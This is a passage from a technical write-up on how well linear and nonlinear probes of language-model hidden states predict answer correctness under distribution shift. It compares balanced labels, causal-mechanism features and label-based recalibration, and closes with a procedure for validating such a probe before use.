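The probe therefore has to combine two facts, because the label is 1 when the answer is right and the word is "True", or when the answer is wrong and the word is "False". This is the negation of exclusive-or. Suppose the hidden state stored correctness as one number and the added word as another. The four combinations would lie at the corners of a square, with the 1s at opposite corners, and no straight line could separate them from the 0s. A linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 even though the hidden state recorded correctness perfectly. It can succeed only if the model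 has already combined the two facts into a single signal, such as whether the added word fits.

A neural network can combine the two facts itself. Bhandari and colleagues used one with three hidden layers, and it beat the best linear probe on TriviaQA for all three models, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.76 compared with 0.61 to 0.71. They conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the correctness signal. But a network should have an advantage on labels like these even if correctness itself is perfectly linear. The linear probes' scores are more surprising, because they suggest that the models had partly combined the two facts.

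The same ability lets a network use confounds again. Suppose short answers are right 70% of the time and long ones 30%. A network that predicts 1 for a short answer followed by "True" or a long one followed by "False" will be right 70% of the time, so length is as useful as it was with ordinary labels. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks might be doing something like this. A linear probe is less vulnerable, but it could still use length if the model's hidden states contain a combination of length and the added word.

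They tested the networks on two datasets not used in training, using the layer that had worked best on TriviaQA. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on ordinary correctness labels, using the hidden state at the end of the answer.

| Model | Test questions | Balanced labels | Ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 |
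| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 |

On the new datasets, balanced labels gave better results in five of six cases. With balanced labels, networks also scored higher than every linear probe in five of six cases. The exception in both comparisons was Qwen on PopQA, where the difference of means scored 0.67 and the network 0.57.

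The comparison changed both the labels and the token, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. With balanced labels, the probe used the hidden state at the added word, where the model may already be computing whether "True" fits. Training on ordinary correctness labels at that token would separate the two effects. The tests also differed, since one ranked answers, the other ranked pairs of an answer and a word, and some of the test sets contained different answers.

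The evidence that the balanced-label probe transfers better comes mostly from Gemma and Llama. Qwen's ordinary probe was already weak on TriviaQA and lost only about 0.01 on HaluEval, while its balanced-label probe lost about 0.05.

PopQA has a labelling problem as well. Many of its questions concern obscure people with common names. Requests to clarify which person was meant made up 4% of Gemma's answers, 16% of Qwen's and 22% of Llama's, and string matching marked them all wrong. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that this labelling hurt transfer, but Llama had the highest share of such requests and the best result on PopQA.

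Shrinking the probe's input can also hurt transfer in ways that results on the original dataset don't show. Reducing Gemma's hidden states to their 32 strongest directions left the probe with 82% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and 86% on HaluEval, but only 26% on PopQA.

Balanced labels are easy to try because they require no new grading. However, a probe trained this way has to use the added word in deployment too. A network trained on hidden states at that word still worked when applied at the end of the answer for Gemma (AUROC 0.70), but not for Llama or Qwen.

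### Features that control the model's answer

Many features of a hidden state correlate with correctness in one dataset without affecting the answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that a probe should use the features the model needs to do the task, because those should stay informative when the questions change superficially.

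One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. A model can answer by checking whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. To find the part of the hidden state that holds the result of the first check, a researcher runs the model on question A, where the price is high enough, and on question B, where it isn't. The researcher then copies a candidate part of B's hidden state into A's and lets the run continue:

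new state = h_A + RRᵀ(h_B − h_A)

The columns of the matrix R are a few perpendicular directions, each of length 1. The formula replaces A's position along those directions with B's and leaves everything else unchanged. If A's answer changes from yes to no, the directions control the answer. A training procedure called distributed alignment search adjusts R so that such swaps have the intended effect as often as possible.

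Huang and colleagues use these directions to predict correctness in two ways. In counterfactual simulation, they copy the part of a new question's hidden state that lies along these directions into runs on questions the model answered correctly. If the answers change as they should, the model has probably computed the necessary value, and its answer to the new question gets a high score. In value probing, they train a linear classifier to identify the value, such as "above" or "below", from that part of the hidden state alone, and use the classifier's confidence as the score. Neither method needs wrong answers for training.

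The experiments tested Llama-3-8B on five tasks, with two changes to each. The table gives AUROCs after four of the ten changes. For output confidence, it shows the best of the versions tried. The ordinary probe uses the last token of the prompt.

| Task and change | Output confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
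| Working out which person a sentence refers to, another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation was best after eight of the ten changes. Value probing was much less consistent.

Both methods require a known mechanism, meaning an intermediate value that the model computes and that determines its answer. Researchers can propose such a value for comparing prices, but nobody has identified one for questions on law or abstract algebra. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues could use only the multiple-choice format, and counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than output confidence (0.79 compared with 0.81) before any change of questions. All ten changes kept the task the same, so the results are weak evidence about moving from trivia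 to mathematics, where the mechanism itself would differ.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested both methods independently on code. Two models wrote programs and then judged them with a single "Yes" or "No". This verdict was the intermediate value, and six directions in the hidden state represented it. Campos and colleagues predicted whether the verdict was right and whether the program passed its tests. They trained on one programming language and tested on the same or another one.

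| Model and method | Verdict right: same language | Verdict right: new language | Program right: same language | Program right: new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, output confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Coder, ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Coder, value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-20b, output confidence | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
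| gpt-oss-20b, ordinary probe | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-20b, value probing | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Value probing helped in one of the four comparisons, Qwen's verdicts in a new language, where it beat the best ordinary method by 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. Counterfactual simulation had the same average there but needed 16 more runs of the model per program. Sets of six random directions did much worse, so the advantage came from the choice of directions rather than their small number.

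For program correctness, which is closest to what a correctness probe predicts, neither method clearly outperformed the best ordinary method. The ordinary probe for gpt-oss lost its entire lead over output confidence when the language changed.

Switching between programming contests and everyday library tasks was harder still. Qwen's verdict predictors trained on contests scored 0.45 to 0.49 on library tasks, while output confidence scored 0.55. Predictors of program correctness did better, but none clearly beat output confidence.

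Directions that control the answer don't always make a useful probe. At some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the directions changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet probes on those directions predicted correctness no better than probes on random directions. Finding the directions also takes several hours of GPU time per layer, so this remedy is hard to recommend unless the task has a well-understood mechanism.

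### Using labels from the new questions

The most direct way to adapt a probe to new questions is to label some of the model's answers to them as correct or incorrect. How to use these labels depends on whether the old probe still generally scores correct answers above incorrect ones on the new questions.

If it does, recalibration is enough. Correcting the bias requires estimating one number, and Platt scaling requires estimating two, so 100 labelled answers can fix a large error. Suppose the probe's average estimate is 0.80 and 60 of 100 answers are right. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.70, but moving the average estimate to almost any value in that range would be an improvement.

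If the probe's ranking has failed on the new questions, its weights need to change. Armstrong and colleagues compared a direction computed from 50 ARC questions with one computed from 50 questions of the new type. Both directions scored the same supplied options, so the weakness of the study's log-probability baseline doesn't affect this comparison. For three small models, the new direction raised accuracy by 25 to 37 percentage points on TruthfulQA and by 10 to 17 points on HellaSwag, which asks how a passage continues. On HellaSwag, two of the three models still did worse with the new direction than with log-probability.

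Refitting a probe on new questions can also make it less accurate than keeping a direction fitted on similar ones. Armstrong and colleagues fitted a new direction for high-school biology on a small set of MMLU questions (MMLU's sets have 10 to 30 per subject). The new direction was about 20 points less accurate than the ARC direction for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 12 points less accurate for Gemma-2-2B, which they attribute to noisy examples.

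The number of labels needed is uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues found that 100 ARC questions worked no better than 50, although each question supplied one right and three wrong options. Cho and colleagues tested a simple classifier based on class averages, using GPT-2 on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was 0.60 with five labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. Both studies used supplied answers. Campos and colleagues leave open whether a few labels would be enough to adapt their code predictors.

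With only a few dozen labels, a sensible compromise is to start from the old weights and penalise changes to them:

objective = average loss on the new answers + (λ/2) × Σ(w_j − old w_j)²

A large λ keeps the old probe almost unchanged, while a small λ makes the probe depend mostly on the new labels. The researcher can choose λ by cross-validation on the new answers, as with the ordinary penalty.

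### Deciding whether to use the probe

None of these remedies works reliably enough to trust without a test on the new questions. A reasonable acceptance procedure has five steps:

1. Hold out whole datasets during development. Train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each. The worst result is a better guide to an unfamiliar set of questions than the average.
2. Fix the layer, token, penalty and threshold before scoring any new answers. In Mishra and colleagues' medical study, choosing layers on the test data made the probe look much more robust than it was.
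3. Draw a random sample of the questions the probe will face in use, generate answers with the deployed model and prompt, and grade them. This is the check set.
4. Compute AUROC and calibration error for the probe and for output confidence on the same answers. If the probe has to choose between answers to the same question, compute the within-question AUROC too. In Campos and colleagues' tests of program correctness in a new language, this was only 0.58 to 0.64, even though the ordinary AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81.
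5. Repeat the check after any change to the model, the prompt, the answer format or the kind of question.

The final check needs labelled answers that weren't used to refit or recalibrate the probe, or to choose between remedies. With 400 labelled answers, a researcher might use 100 to adapt the probe and keep 300 for the check.

The check set often has to be larger than people expect. The table shows the uncertainty around a measured AUROC of 0.70, assuming one answer per question and normally distributed scores.

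| Right answers | Wrong answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| 180 | 20 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a probe that scores 0.70 could be barely useful or fairly good. The number of answers of the rarer kind limits how precise the score is. If the model is right 90% of the time, 200 random answers contain only about 20 wrong ones, so finding 100 wrong answers means grading about 1,000.

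Showing that the probe beats output confidence can take even more labels. Suppose the probe scores 0.70 and output confidence scores 0.66 on the same 100 right and 100 wrong answers. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.07, so the gap of 0.04 could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to ±0.04 would take about 350 answers of each kind. Campos and colleagues compute such intervals by resampling whole problems 2,000 times and scoring every method on the same samples. Resampling whole problems also accounts for having several answers to one problem.

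When the interval includes zero, output confidence is the safer choice. It needs no training labels, and in Campos and colleagues' study, changing the programming language lowered its performance by less than 0.01.

A probe needs to be checked again when the model changes, even if the two models are closely related. Cho and colleagues applied a probe trained on GPT-2 to GPT-2 Medium and got an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium itself. The probe trained on GPT-2 Medium got 0.50 on GPT-2. Fine-tuning a model doesn't always make its probe less accurate. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-chat to judge whether answers were true, their old logistic regression was 75% accurate on the new model, up from 69% on the original. That fine-tuning taught the model the same distinction the probe was trained to detect, so an update made for another purpose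 could easily lower the probe's accuracy.
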